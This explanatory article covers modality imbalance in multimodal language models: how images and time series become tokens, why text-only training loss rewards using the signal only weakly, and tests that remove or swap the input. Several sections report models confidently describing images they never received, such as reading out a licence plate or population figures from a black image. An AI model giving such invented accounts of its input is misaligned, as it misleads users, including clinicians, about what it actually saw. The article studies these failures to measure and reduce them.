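# Modality imbalance: why multimodal models trained on text under-use images and time series

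## How a language model is given images and time series

A multimodal language model accepts other kinds of data alongside text, such as photographs, audio or sequences of measurements. Each kind of input is called a modality. Such a model can answer questions about an X-ray or summarise a year of sales figures, but it can also produce fluent text that contradicts its input. Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) give an example in *CaTS-Bench*, a collection of time series with reference descriptions. They gave Idefics 2, a language model that also accepts images, the yearly death rate in Papua New Guinea from 2017 to 2021, both as numbers and as a line plot. The model's caption described the rate as "increasing since 2017", but the rate fell to 6.40 deaths per 1,000 people in 2020, the lowest of the five years, before rising to 6.68 in 2021.

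One possible cause of such errors is modality imbalance, in which a model relies on one modality, usually text, more than the task warrants. The model then answers largely from the wording of the question and from general knowledge. How this can happen depends on how images and time series enter the model and on what the training rewards.

### Tokens, attention and next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, the units into which software splits text: a short word, a piece of a longer one, a punctuation mark. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Inside each layer, a step known as attention lets every position draw on the positions before it. For position $i$ the model computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and adds up the vectors $v_j$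 from those positions in proportion:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}=1.$$

The weights depend on the content, so they differ between inputs. A position whose weight is near zero contributes almost nothing at that step. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token.

Before the model receives any images, developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters to raise the probability of the token that comes next. This pretraining gives the model a strong tendency to continue text in the usual way, for example by saying that a pig has four legs or that an economic index tends to go up. This tendency is the language prior, which determines the answer the model would favour before using any image or time series.

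### Turning an image or a series into tokens

To add images, developers usually attach a vision encoder and a projector to the pretrained language model. *Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this standard arrangement. The vision encoder, itself a pretrained network, converts the image into a sequence of feature vectors, one for each small patch of the image. The projector, a much smaller network, then maps each feature vector to the length the language model uses for its text tokens. The resulting visual tokens join the text tokens in a single sequence, and attention runs over all of them.

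The number of visual tokens limits how much image detail the language model receives. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available vision-language model, with at most 256 visual tokens per image in a low-compute setting and 1,024 to 2,560 in a high-compute one. Some models, such as Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, depart from the standard arrangement by keeping the image out of the token sequence and giving the text positions access to it through separate attention layers.

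Developers can give a language model a time series in three ways. They can write the numbers out as text, plot them and treat the plot as an image, or pass the raw values through an encoder built for time series. *TimeSense* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder. It pairs every value with its index, because cutting up the series would otherwise lose the position of each piece. It then cuts the series into patches that do not overlap, and a small network turns each patch into one token. With patches of eight points, a series of 256 measurements becomes 32 tokens, which go into the text between markers for the start and end of the series.

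Writing a time series as text keeps every digit but makes the input very long. In *MMTA* (2026), a benchmark that combines series, text and images, fine-tuning a model on series written as text ran out of memory on a 140-gigabyte processor for two of the datasets. The version with an encoder could train on both, but it was less suited to reading exact values because patches compress them.

*BEDTime* (Sen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern. It tested whether models could tell if a description fitted a series, a true-or-false question on which guessing scores 50%. Qwen2.5-14B, reading the numbers as text, scored 61% on stock prices 12 points long and 51% on synthetic series 2,048 points long. ChatTS-14B, which adds a series encoder to a close relative of that model, scored 42% on the stock prices and 78% on the synthetic series. The two models also differ in their training,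 so the encoder may not explain the whole gap. GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest model in the comparison, did better with plots than with text, scoring 97% against 89% on the synthetic series and 79% against 68% on the stock prices.

### Which positions the training scores

Once the parts are connected, developers train the combined model on examples that each hold a signal (the non-text input that the question is about), a question and a reference answer. The usual objective is the one from pretraining. For an answer of $K$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_K$, Wang and colleagues write it as

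$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P\left(y_k \mid \text{signal},\ \text{question},\ y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}\right).$$

The loss is small when the model gives each correct answer token a high probability. With natural logarithms, a token that gets probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one that gets 0.1 adds about 2.3. The sum runs over the answer and over nothing else:

| Part of the sequence | Example | Can the answer draw on it? | Does the loss score it? |
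|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 32 tokens from a 256-point series | Yes | No |
| Question | "What is the overall trend?" | Yes | No |
| Answer | "The series is falling." | Yes, each token on those before it | Yes |

This kind of training is text-only supervision. The model never has to predict a patch of the image or a segment of the time series, and no term in the loss measures whether the image or time series tokens retain the information the encoder put into them.

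The signal's tokens are still trained indirectly. The answer positions can attend to them, so a correction to the answer also passes back through attention to the projector, and to the encoder unless the developers have frozen it. Corrections reach the tokens only by this path, so the tokens change in whatever way makes the answer's words more probable. How strongly this pushes the model towards using the signal depends on how well the question alone predicts the answer.

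The formula varies between papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look*, average over all the answer tokens in the training data, so a long answer counts for more than a short one. Zhang and colleagues average their text loss over every text position after the series, and add a separate loss on the series itself. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) studies models without a vision encoder, and its multimodal loss is still an average over text tokens. In unified models, which generate images as well as text, the loss also covers image tokens when the image is the output. When the image is part of the prompt, its tokens serve as context and are left out of the loss, as *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) specifies for its own loss.

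### Three ways to contradict the data

At least three different faults can lead a model to make the same false statement about an image or a time series, though people often attribute any such statement to the model "ignoring" the input.

The model may be unable to perceive a relevant feature because the feature never reached the language model in usable form. For example, when Zhang and colleagues lengthened the patches in TimeSense from 8 points to 64, accuracy at locating change points in a single series fell from 98% to 22%, while accuracy on the overall trend stayed at 99%. Images can lose detail too. Ding and colleagues raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on questions about small objects in large pictures from 59% to 83% by giving it more visual tokens. In medicine, the lost detail may be the part that matters. *Large language models in medical time series analysis* (2026), a review, lists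 subtle waveform shape and the relations between channels among the things that conversion can discard.

Alternatively, the model may perceive the feature and not use it. Ding and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B a picture of a pig edited to change the number of legs. The model's boxes followed the edit when it was asked to draw one around every leg, but when asked how many legs the pig had, it gave the same answer as for the unedited picture. Putting the model's own boxes into the prompt before the question raised accuracy on edited pictures of this type from 8% to 30%. For some of these pictures, then, the model could already extract the right count but had answered with the familiar one. Newer and larger models still do this. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which examined GPT-6 Astra among other models, describes leading models that detect a misspelled word in an image and then transcribe it with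 the correct spelling. It gives this as an example and does not estimate how common it is.

The model may also invent a detail. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA 1.6, another vision-language model, on their captions and asked it to describe a productivity index for Malawi. Its caption compared the series with a "historical mean" of 94.84, but the reference caption gives 61.88. The prompts in this test leave out summary statistics, so the model was not given the mean. Zhou and colleagues attribute the error to the training loss, because reference captions often state such averages and a caption in the expected form with a wrong number gets a lower loss than one with no number. A model can therefore read its input correctly and still add something that is not there. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, distinguish invented details about a real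 image from a more drastic failure, in which the model answers as though it had the right image when the image is blank or belongs to a different question. They call this a mirage, a term from earlier work.

The output alone seldom shows which fault produced it. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model that describes a dog photographed on grassland as a sheep. The model may have mistaken the dog's shape for a sheep's, or it may have not used the picture and completed the phrase about a grazing animal with the most likely word. The caption about Papua New Guinea is just as ambiguous. Idefics 2 gave the 2021 value correctly, so it had read part of the series. It may have failed to read the 2020 figure, read it but described the usual rising rate anyway, or filled in the middle years without using the data. Knowing how the data was given to the model does not identify the fault either.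 *PATRA* (2026) shows a series with a repeating cycle that both a text-only model and ChatTS, which has a series encoder, describe as simply increasing.

Distinguishing the faults matters because they need different fixes. *To See or To Please* (2026) suggests that a model that cannot perceive the image may need a retrained encoder, while one that perceives the image but ignores it needs better fusion of image and text, or different alignment training. More visual tokens would not help a model that already draws boxes around the right number of legs.

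Separating failures to see from failures to use what was seen takes extra measurements, which can also mislead. Ding and colleagues count a failure as one of seeing when the boxes a model draws around objects are wrong. On counting questions about edited pictures, 69% of all Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were failures to see by this rule, and 27% were failures to use evidence the model had seen. For InternVL3.5-8B, the shares were 89% and 4%. But InternVL may just be bad at drawing boxes. On the small-object questions, its boxes were right 0.5% of the time, while its answers were right 53% of the time, compared with 35% when it had no image. It was getting some information from pictures in which it could not box the object, so the 89% probably overstates how often it failed to see.

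### Two meanings of "modality imbalance"

The term "modality imbalance" also has an older use that is still current. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two uses in *Modal Aphasia*, a study of models that can draw things they cannot describe. In work on classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed set of categories, the term means that one modality outperforms the others when developers train a model on all of them together. Any modality can be the stronger one. A video classifier, for example, might come to depend on the soundtrack and learn little from the frames. The proposed explanations concern joint training, in which the model may learn from and overfit to each modality at a different speed, or one modality may dominate the shared loss.

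In work on language models, and from here on, the term means that the model leans on text and under-uses the image or series in its prompt. Researchers first blamed training the language model and vision encoder separately, but Aerni and colleagues cite a report of the same behaviour in GPT-4o, whose modalities probably share one representation. Researchers in the two fields also borrow from each other. *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses "modality bias" for the language-model problem and lists different learning speeds, an explanation from the classifier work, among the causes.

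Zheng and colleagues also propose a ratio of the dominant modality's contribution to that of the under-used one. They intend it as an illustration, not something to calculate, and their experiment suggests why. On a benchmark of university-level questions with four options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48% with picture and text, 35% with the text and a blank white picture, and 29% with the picture and a generic instruction in place of the question. Removing the text lowered the score more, but the text contained the question. Two inputs to a classifier can be competing sources of evidence for the same label, whereas the text given to a language model also sets the task. Some dependence on text is therefore necessary, and a larger contribution from it is not in itself a fault.

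## Why training on text alone gives little reason to use the signal

Since a model has to rely on text to some extent, it is useful to measure how much higher its training loss is when it relies on text alone. Ahmed and colleagues derived that this increase exactly equals the information the signal adds about the answer once the question is known. For many questions, this is small.

### The cost of ignoring the signal

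If the question $Q$, the signal $V$ and the answer $A$ come from the training distribution, the average text loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ is the expected value of $-\log p_\theta(A\mid Q,V)$.

Two entropies set limits on this loss. Entropy measures uncertainty as the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the true probability of the outcome that occurs. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. $H(A\mid Q,V)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after seeing both the question and the signal. It is rarely zero for long answers, because there are many ways to word a correct one. $H(A\mid Q)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the question alone.

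The derivation starts with a single question and signal. If the answers follow the probabilities $p(a)$ and the model assigns $r(a)$, the expected loss is

$$\sum_a p(a)\left(-\log r(a)\right)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $r$ is from $p$. It is never negative and is zero only when $r$ equals $p$. The best possible model therefore reproduces $p(a\mid q,v)$ for every question and signal, and its loss is $H(A\mid Q,V)$.

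A model that ignores the signal has to give the same answer probabilities for every signal that accompanies a given question. By the same formula, its best choice is $p(a\mid q)$, the mix of answers that the question has across the training data, and its loss is $H(A\mid Q)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\underbrace{H(A\mid Q)}_{\text{lowest loss without the signal}}-\underbrace{H(A\mid Q,V)}_{\text{lowest loss overall}}=I(A;V\mid Q).$$

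The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which seeing the signal reduces uncertainty about the answer. Ahmed and colleagues call it the "text-sufficiency" of the data, a confusing name because a small value means the text suffices.

The proof is for images, but no step depends on the signal being an image, so the result holds for time series too. It does assume that the model can represent any set of answer probabilities, and it concerns the loss over the whole distribution, not the loss on a finite training set.

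### A series that usually rises

Suppose every training example asks for the trend of a series, and every answer is the same 20-token sentence except for one token. That token is "rising" for 90% of the series and "falling" for the other 10%. The series settles which word is right, so a model that reads it can reach a loss of zero. The best model that ignores it gives "rising" a probability of 0.9 every time, at a cost of

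$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1=0.095+0.230=0.325\ \text{nats}.$$

That is about 0.016 nats per token when averaged over the 20 tokens of the answer. If the model always picks the most probable word, it outputs "rising" for every series, which is correct 90% of the time but wrong for every series that falls.

The falling series make up a tenth of the data but account for 71% of the extra loss, since each one costs 2.30 nats and each rising one only 0.11. The penalty for ignoring the series therefore depends heavily on how many exceptions the training data contains:

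| Share of series that rise | Extra loss on the one word (nats) | Averaged over 20 tokens | Accuracy without the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.035 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.562 | 0.028 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.016 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.003 | 99% |

The per-token figure is easy to over-interpret, because dividing every loss by 20 does not change which model has the lower one. Once the model has learned the other 19 tokens, which never vary, the 0.325 nats are all the loss it has left to remove. Dilution matters more for real captions, whose wording varies in ways that no model can predict. The gap of 0.016 is then added to a much larger loss that training cannot remove, and someone watching the training curve could easily miss it. Dilution matters less for short answers, and the median reference answer in the data that Ahmed and colleagues used for fine-tuning was three tokens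 long.

### How much images add in practice

Calculating $I(A;V\mid Q)$ requires the true answer probabilities, which are unknown for real datasets. Ahmed and colleagues made a rougher comparison by having five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer about 4,750 questions from ten existing benchmarks, once with the image and once without.

At least one of the five models was right without the image on 46% of the questions, but guessing explains much of this. On the multiple-choice questions the share was 61%, and five models guessing independently would reach 70%. The average accuracies are more informative. Accuracy rose from 12% without the image to 89% with it on questions about scanned documents, but only from 41% to 43% on a set of expert-level medical questions.

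A small rise does not prove that the images add little, because a model that cannot interpret a scan gains nothing from it even if the scan contains the answer. The large rise on documents shows that these models do use images when the question gives them little information. None of them is close to ignoring every image, as the model in the proof does.

The argument works better for one kind of question at a time. $I(A;V\mid Q)$ is an average over questions, so a training set can have a low average and still contain many questions that require the signal. A model trained on it could learn to read values off a chart but answer questions about the trend by giving the usual answer. The edited pig that Ding and colleagues showed to Qwen3-VL-8B fits this pattern. Almost every picture of a pig shows four legs, so the picture adds almost no information about how many legs a pig has.

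### Why the small cost is not a full explanation

The incentive in the example is small, at 0.325 nats, but the model with the lowest loss still uses the series. The same is true whenever the signal adds any information, so the proof alone cannot explain why a trained model would ignore its input.

Ahmed and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly, writing that the training loss "cannot identify grounding" and that neither more data from the same source nor more optimisation can separate a model that uses the image from one that does not. This holds only up to a tolerance, because they count any model whose loss is within some small amount $\varepsilon$ of the minimum as near-optimal, even if it ignores the image. But if the loss of the model that ignores the image is at all above the minimum, the loss still ranks the two models correctly, and enough data and training should favour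 the one that uses the image. In a remark after the proof, they acknowledge that it does not show that training ends at a model that ignores the image.

Neglect therefore needs a further cause in how training proceeds. There are several candidates, and the evidence for them is weaker than the proof.

### When the text pathway learns first

Ahmed and colleagues favour gradient starvation as a candidate explanation, a term they take from earlier work on neural networks. A network corrects its parameters in proportion to its remaining error. If it removes most of the error early on by using one feature of the input, little is left to drive learning from the others. In a multimodal language model, pretraining gives the text pathway a long head start.

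A very small model shows the size of the effect. Let the log-odds of "rising" be $b+ws$, where $b$ is the contribution from the text, $s$ is $+1$ for a rising series and $-1$ for a falling one, and $w$ is the weight on the series. Training starts with $w=0$. Gradient descent then raises $w$ at a rate proportional to the average of $(y-p)s$, where $y$ is 1 if the series rises and 0 if it falls, and $p$ is the model's probability of "rising".

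If the model has no expectation from the text, $p$ is 0.5 and the error is 0.5 on every series, so the average is 0.5. If it has already learned that 90% of series rise, the error is 0.1 on the rising ones and 0.9 on the falling ones:

$$0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9=0.18.$$

Once the model has learned the base rate, the push towards using the series is 64% smaller. If 99% of the series rise, the push drops to 0.02, a reduction of 96%.

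In this small model, starvation only delays learning. The push stays at 0.18 until $w$ starts to grow, which it eventually does. In a real model, the projector also has to learn to produce a clean $s$. But $w$ barely grows while $s$ is mostly noise, and almost no correction reaches the projector while $w$ is near zero. A weak push could therefore leave both $w$ and the projector stuck for a long time, possibly until training ends.

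Developers often train the projector on image captions first. When the prompt is only a request to describe the picture, the caption depends heavily on the picture, so the text alone cannot remove most of the error. Starvation, in which the text removes most of the error and leaves the model little reason to use the image, is more plausible later, during training on questions whose answers are easy to guess.

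Ahmed and colleagues present starvation as a hypothesis, and their comparison of models does not confirm it or rule it out. They measured how often ten finished models treated a blank or wrong image as if it were the right one. Before any retraining, the rates ranged from 45% to 88%. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which keeps images out of the token sequence, had a rate of 71%, close to the average of 67% for the other nine. The behaviour is common. It does not seem to depend on how the image enters the model, though one model is weak evidence for that. But a high rate in a finished model could have many causes. A direct test of the hypothesis would track the gradients in the signal pathway during training and compare runs where the text pathway starts strong with runs where it starts weak.

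### How corrections reach the signal's tokens

A different explanation concerns the route that corrections take to the signal's tokens, which runs only through attention. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, argue that corrections weaken along this route. In the last layer, the image tokens' own outputs play no part in predicting the answer, so their gradient is exactly zero. In earlier layers, the attention weights set the size of a correction. The output $o_i$ at position $i$ is the sum of the vectors $v_j$ weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$, so the gradient that reaches the vector of an image token $j$ is

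$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j}=\sum_i\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i}.$$

If an image token has an attention weight of 0.001 at an answer position, the token's vector receives a thousandth of the correction at that position. Training also does little to raise a small weight, because a small increase in the score behind $\alpha_{ij}$ changes $o_i$ in proportion to $\alpha_{ij}(v_j-o_i)$, which itself scales with the weight. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki conclude that the text loss does not guarantee a minimum gradient for image tokens, and they propose an additional loss that acts on those tokens directly.

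The formula is correct, but it is less clear how much it explains. The zero gradient in the last layer is harmless because nothing uses those outputs. In earlier layers, tiny corrections to individual tokens can still add up, because all the image tokens pass through the same projector, which receives the sum of their corrections. If many of the tokens are redundant, a weak correction to any one of them matters little. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's gradient by its recent size, so a consistently small gradient does not necessarily mean slow learning.

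The missing direct gradient is also unlikely to be the whole cause. The question's tokens are corrected by the same indirect route, yet models have no trouble using the question. Pretraining scored text at almost every position, so the model could already represent questions before it was trained on any images. The indirect route therefore probably slows the signal's catching up rather than causing it to fall behind.

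### Greedy learning and modality competition

Older work on classifiers offers two more explanations. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed that a network trained on several modalities comes to rely on the one it learns from fastest and then stops learning from the others. They called this greedy learning.

Their networks had two branches, one for each modality, with connections that passed information between them. To measure how much a branch depended on the other modality, they replaced the incoming information with its average over the training data and recorded the relative drop in accuracy. On a hand-gesture task with colour video and depth images, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy and the depth branch lost 1%, so the network was relying almost entirely on depth.

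Wu and colleagues also tested the supposed cause by changing it. They estimated how fast the network was learning from each modality, from the ratio of gradient size to parameter size, and adjusted training to favour the slower one. This improved accuracy on new data in three datasets, which supports their hypothesis better than the imbalance alone does.

In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved a related result for a simpler network, in which each modality has a one-layer encoder and the classifier adds the two encoders' outputs. When gradient descent trains everything jointly, the network learns only some of the modalities properly. These are the ones that happen to correlate better with their encoder's random starting values. This happens partly because the activation function is nearly flat close to zero, so a neuron that barely responds to a feature receives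 almost no gradient, while one that starts with a slightly stronger response gets a larger gradient and its response grows faster. In an experiment on classifying items from pictures and text, the jointly trained network did worse than the better of two networks each trained on a single modality.

Neither result transfers directly to language models. Both concern classifiers, and Wu and colleagues gave each branch its own loss, which a language model does not have. The proof by Huang and colleagues also assumes simplified data and random starting values, whereas the text pathway in a multimodal language model starts from extensive pretraining. A reasonable guess by analogy is that this pretraining makes text dominate every time, but the theorem does not cover that case.

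### Inputs that the loss never scores

Ahmed and colleagues' second proposition covers questions whose signal is missing or belongs to a different question. They assume that the training data contains no such cases. The loss is an average over the training data, so it does not depend on how the model answers in these cases. A model that declines to answer a question about a blank image has the same loss as one that invents an answer, provided the two models behave identically otherwise.

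The model still has to output something. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it fills the gap by averaging over the images that it would expect to accompany the question:

$$p_\theta(a\mid q,\text{no image})=\sum_{v}\hat p(v\mid q)\;p_\theta(a\mid q,v).$$

Here $\hat p(v\mid q)$ is the probability the model assigns to each image $v$ given only the question. If one kind of image is much more likely than the others, the result is close to an answer about that image. They add that people tend to collect images, and ask questions about them, because the images show something noteworthy. The imagined image would then be noteworthy too, which would fit Asadi and colleagues' earlier finding that models describing medical images they never received tend to give alarming diagnoses.

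One of their examples looks very much like this. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a black image and asked how much a population had grown between 1999 and 2013. The model listed 45 million for 1999 and 60 million for 2013, as though it had read both numbers from the image.

By definition, the loss leaves these answers undetermined. The idea that the model fills in a likely image is an assumption, and the outputs do not confirm it. The model could equally be writing the kind of numbers that usually follow such a question without representing anything like an image, and the loss penalises neither behaviour.

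The formula also implies that testing a model on a blank input may not reveal whether it uses the series it is given. Suppose a model reads every series perfectly and, when given none, expects rising and falling series to be as common as in the training data. It then averages over both and assigns "rising" a probability of 0.9, exactly as the model that ignores every series does. Yet the first model is right about every falling series and the second about none. Inventing an answer for a blank image is a fault, but it does not show that the model under-uses the images it does receive.

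Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,000 ordinary examples, each with its correct image. Accuracy on questions with the right image rose from 49% to 56%, but the share of blank or wrong images that the model treated as valid evidence also rose, from 45% to 96%. For blank images, it reached 100%.

The result fits the claim that ordinary training does nothing to discourage such answers, but part of the rise may come from the fine-tuning data teaching the model to answer briefly. A model that answers in a word or two has less room to mention that the image is blank. When the same group instructed the original model to answer directly without explanation, the rate rose from 45% to 90% without any training. The original model's 45% also shows that something in its earlier training had taught it to object some of the time, so the premise that training data never covers such cases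 is probably too strong for models already in use.

### Data, backbone or objective

These explanations variously attribute the problem to the training data, the pretrained language model (often called the backbone) or the training objective. They are compatible, and their effects combine in the small model above. The data determines how much error remains once the model has learned the base rate, and pretraining determines how early it learns that rate. The objective determines whether anything besides that error acts on the signal's tokens.

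The first proposition supports blaming the data, because $I(A;V\mid Q)$ depends only on the data. With the same model and loss function, training on equal numbers of rising and falling series raises the penalty for ignoring the series from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. Wu and colleagues also cite studies from 2016 onwards in which networks that answered questions about images ignored the image and relied on regularities between questions and answers. Those networks predate today's large pretrained language models, so the fault can occur without a large pretrained backbone. Ahmed and colleagues present the objective as the cause, but their remedy gets most of its effect from applying the ordinary loss to extra examples with blank and wrong images.

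In practice, people can balance training data only for the regularities they have noticed, and a large training set contains many others. Balancing also gives the model a false base rate. If 90% of real series rise, a model trained on equal numbers of rising and falling series will predict "falling" too often when a series is hard to read.

Attributing the imbalance to the backbone explains why text dominates, whereas in the classifiers any modality could dominate. It also explains errors that the multimodal training data may never have taught, such as expectations about animals or economies that come from reading. But Ahmed and colleagues' results for three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL do not fit the simplest version of this explanation, in which a stronger language model uses images less. The rate of treating blank or wrong images as valid fell from 45% in the model with 7 billion parameters to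 39% at 32 billion and 28% at 72 billion. Most of the fall was on blank images. For wrong images of the right kind, such as a different chest X-ray, the rates were 38%, 39% and 30%. These tests used invalid images, so they are weak evidence of how well the larger models use valid ones.

The training objective matters most when the data cannot change. If nearly all of a hospital's heart recordings are normal, the text loss will always give the model little incentive to read them. A loss that scores the signal's own tokens, like the one Esmaeilkhani and Latecki propose, does not weaken as answers become easier to guess, but it cannot guarantee that the model will use the preserved information when answering.

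## Testing whether answers change when the signal is removed

The simplest way to check whether a trained model uses its images is to remove them and see which answers change. This removal test needs no access to the model's internals, so anyone who can send the model a question can run it. The result depends heavily on what replaces the image and how the tester scores the answers.

### Five versions of the same question

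A full test puts every question to the model five times and changes only the image. For a question about a fracture in a wrist X-ray, the versions would be:

| Image supplied | Example | What the answers show |
|---|---|---|
| True | The patient's own X-ray | Accuracy in normal use |
| None | The question alone | How far the wording and general knowledge go |
| Blank | A black picture | Whether the model notices that the picture is empty |
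| Wrong, same kind | Another patient's wrist X-ray | Whether the answer depends on the details of this image |
| Unrelated | A street scene | Whether the model checks that the image fits the question at all |

Ahmed and colleagues ran all of these except the second on 1,000 questions they had kept out of training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B treated blank images as valid evidence 74% of the time, wrong images of the same kind 38% of the time, and unrelated images 24% of the time.

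These rates depend on the scoring rule. The judge, GPT-5.5, read a caption of the image the model had received and did not count responses that correctly described a wrong image. A simpler judge that read only the response did count them, which raised the range for the ten unmodified models from 45–88% to 70–98%. Both judges flag too many responses. When people labelled 420 of the responses, they agreed with about 60% of the caption-reading judge's flags and 48% of the simpler judge's.

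Wrong images of the same kind are the hardest to score because another patient's X-ray may also show what the question asks about. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with these images, compared with 13 of 140 with blank images.

The tester also has to decide whether to edit a prompt that mentions the image. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) removes every reference to a withheld input. Leaving the prompt unchanged simulates a failed upload, in which the user believes the image is there. A model might sensibly answer from general knowledge when the references are removed, but it should point out that the image is missing when they remain.

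### Deleting images and shuffling them

A tester can shuffle images instead of deleting them, so that each question is paired with a picture from another question. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, prefer this because a blank picture is unlike anything in ordinary use and may cause unpredictable behaviour. Shuffling keeps every picture natural, but it creates mismatched pairs, which models also rarely see in training.

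Shuffling and deleting also measure different things. Suppose 90% of the X-rays in a test show no fracture, and a model reads every X-ray perfectly. If it gets no image, it answers "no" every time and is right 90% of the time. If it gets another patient's X-ray, it answers correctly for that patient, which is the right answer for the original patient only when the two agree:

$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82.$$

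A model that ignores images scores 90% in both cases. Shuffling can therefore push a model that reads its images below the score it would get from the text alone.

This seems to have happened in the experiments by Madaan and colleagues. On counting questions about everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, accuracy with shuffled pictures was 4%, well below the 22% baseline, measured with both the picture and the question taken from elsewhere. The models were probably counting objects in the wrong photograph. On questions about objects' relative positions, accuracy with shuffled pictures was 54%, against a baseline of 32%. The average over the two kinds of question was close to the baseline and hid both effects.

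### Describing images that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "mirage". It also introduced Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, to measure how often models describe images they never received. Each question is about an image, but the prompt neither includes the image nor says that it is missing.

The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others from the same families. On average, they gave confident visual details more than 60% of the time. In one answer Gemini-3-Pro read out a Texas licence plate, and in another it counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

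Mirage rates depended heavily on the prompt. Most models had rates of 90% to 100% when the prompt included an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. The companies' chat products detected the missing image more often than the same models did when called through an API, but adding a line stating that there was one attachment removed most of that advantage.

Phantom-0 measures how models respond when an image is missing, as when an upload fails silently in a hospital system, not how they use images they receive. The scoring is also crude, because GPT-5 judged only whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Any response that did neither counted as a mirage, even a short answer that described nothing.

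### Scoring accuracy without images

On questions with known answers, the tester can compare a model's accuracy with and without the image. Asadi and colleagues divide the accuracy without the image by the accuracy with it and call the result the mirage score. A model that scores 80% with the image and 60% without it has a mirage score of $60/80=75\%$.

This overstates how much the text contributes, because some answers are lucky guesses. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores 25%, so it would still "retain" $25/80=31\%$. Subtracting the chance score $c$ from both accuracies corrects for this:

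$$\frac{a_{\text{without}}-c}{a_{\text{with}}-c}=\frac{60-25}{80-25}=\frac{35}{55}=64\%.$$

Correcting for chance can change the conclusion. The table applies the correction to this example and to published results. For the results from Madaan and colleagues, which use shuffled pictures, chance is the score when both pictures and questions are shuffled. For the results from Asadi and colleagues, which use no pictures, chance is 20% because the questions have five options.

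| Test | With image | Without | Chance | Raw share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 60% | 25% | 75% | 64% |
| AI2D, science diagrams (Madaan) | 77% | 61% | 26% | 79% | 69% |
| POPE, whether an object is present (Madaan) | 90% | 56% | 50% | 62% | 15% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 (Asadi) | 66% | 44% | 20% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro (Asadi) | 78% | 38% | 20% | 49% | 31% |

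POPE looks fairly easy without the right picture until the correction shows that nearly all of the remaining score is guessing.

A model that refuses every question without an image scores zero, which is below chance, even though it should refuse. Empty responses are worse because they don't show what the model knows. When Ahmed and colleagues limited most models to 128 tokens per answer, GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images and 38% of those with them. Testers should therefore report refusals and empty responses separately.

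The drop in accuracy also doesn't show how many answers changed. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the model could have gone from right to wrong on 20% of the questions and from wrong to right on none. It could also have gone from right to wrong on 40% and from wrong to right on 20%. Comparing its answers to each question with and without the signal distinguishes these cases.

### What frontier models kept

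Asadi and colleagues calculated mirage scores, the share of accuracy a model keeps without images, for GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six image and video benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and those on medical benchmarks were towards the top.

These are raw shares, not corrected for guessing. VQA-RAD consists here of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, so a model that guessed without seeing the images would keep at least half of any score. The prompts for the medical benchmarks also named the dataset, and in a separate test, naming the dataset raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images. That suggests the model had learned something about these benchmarks, perhaps from leaked questions.

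The claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them also looks too strong. Gemini-3-Pro, the newest Gemini model in the study, correctly answered 758 of the 2,000 expert-level medical questions in MedXpertQA-MM (38%) without images. Adding the images raised its accuracy by another 40 percentage points, although the published counts may come from a different run than the averages.

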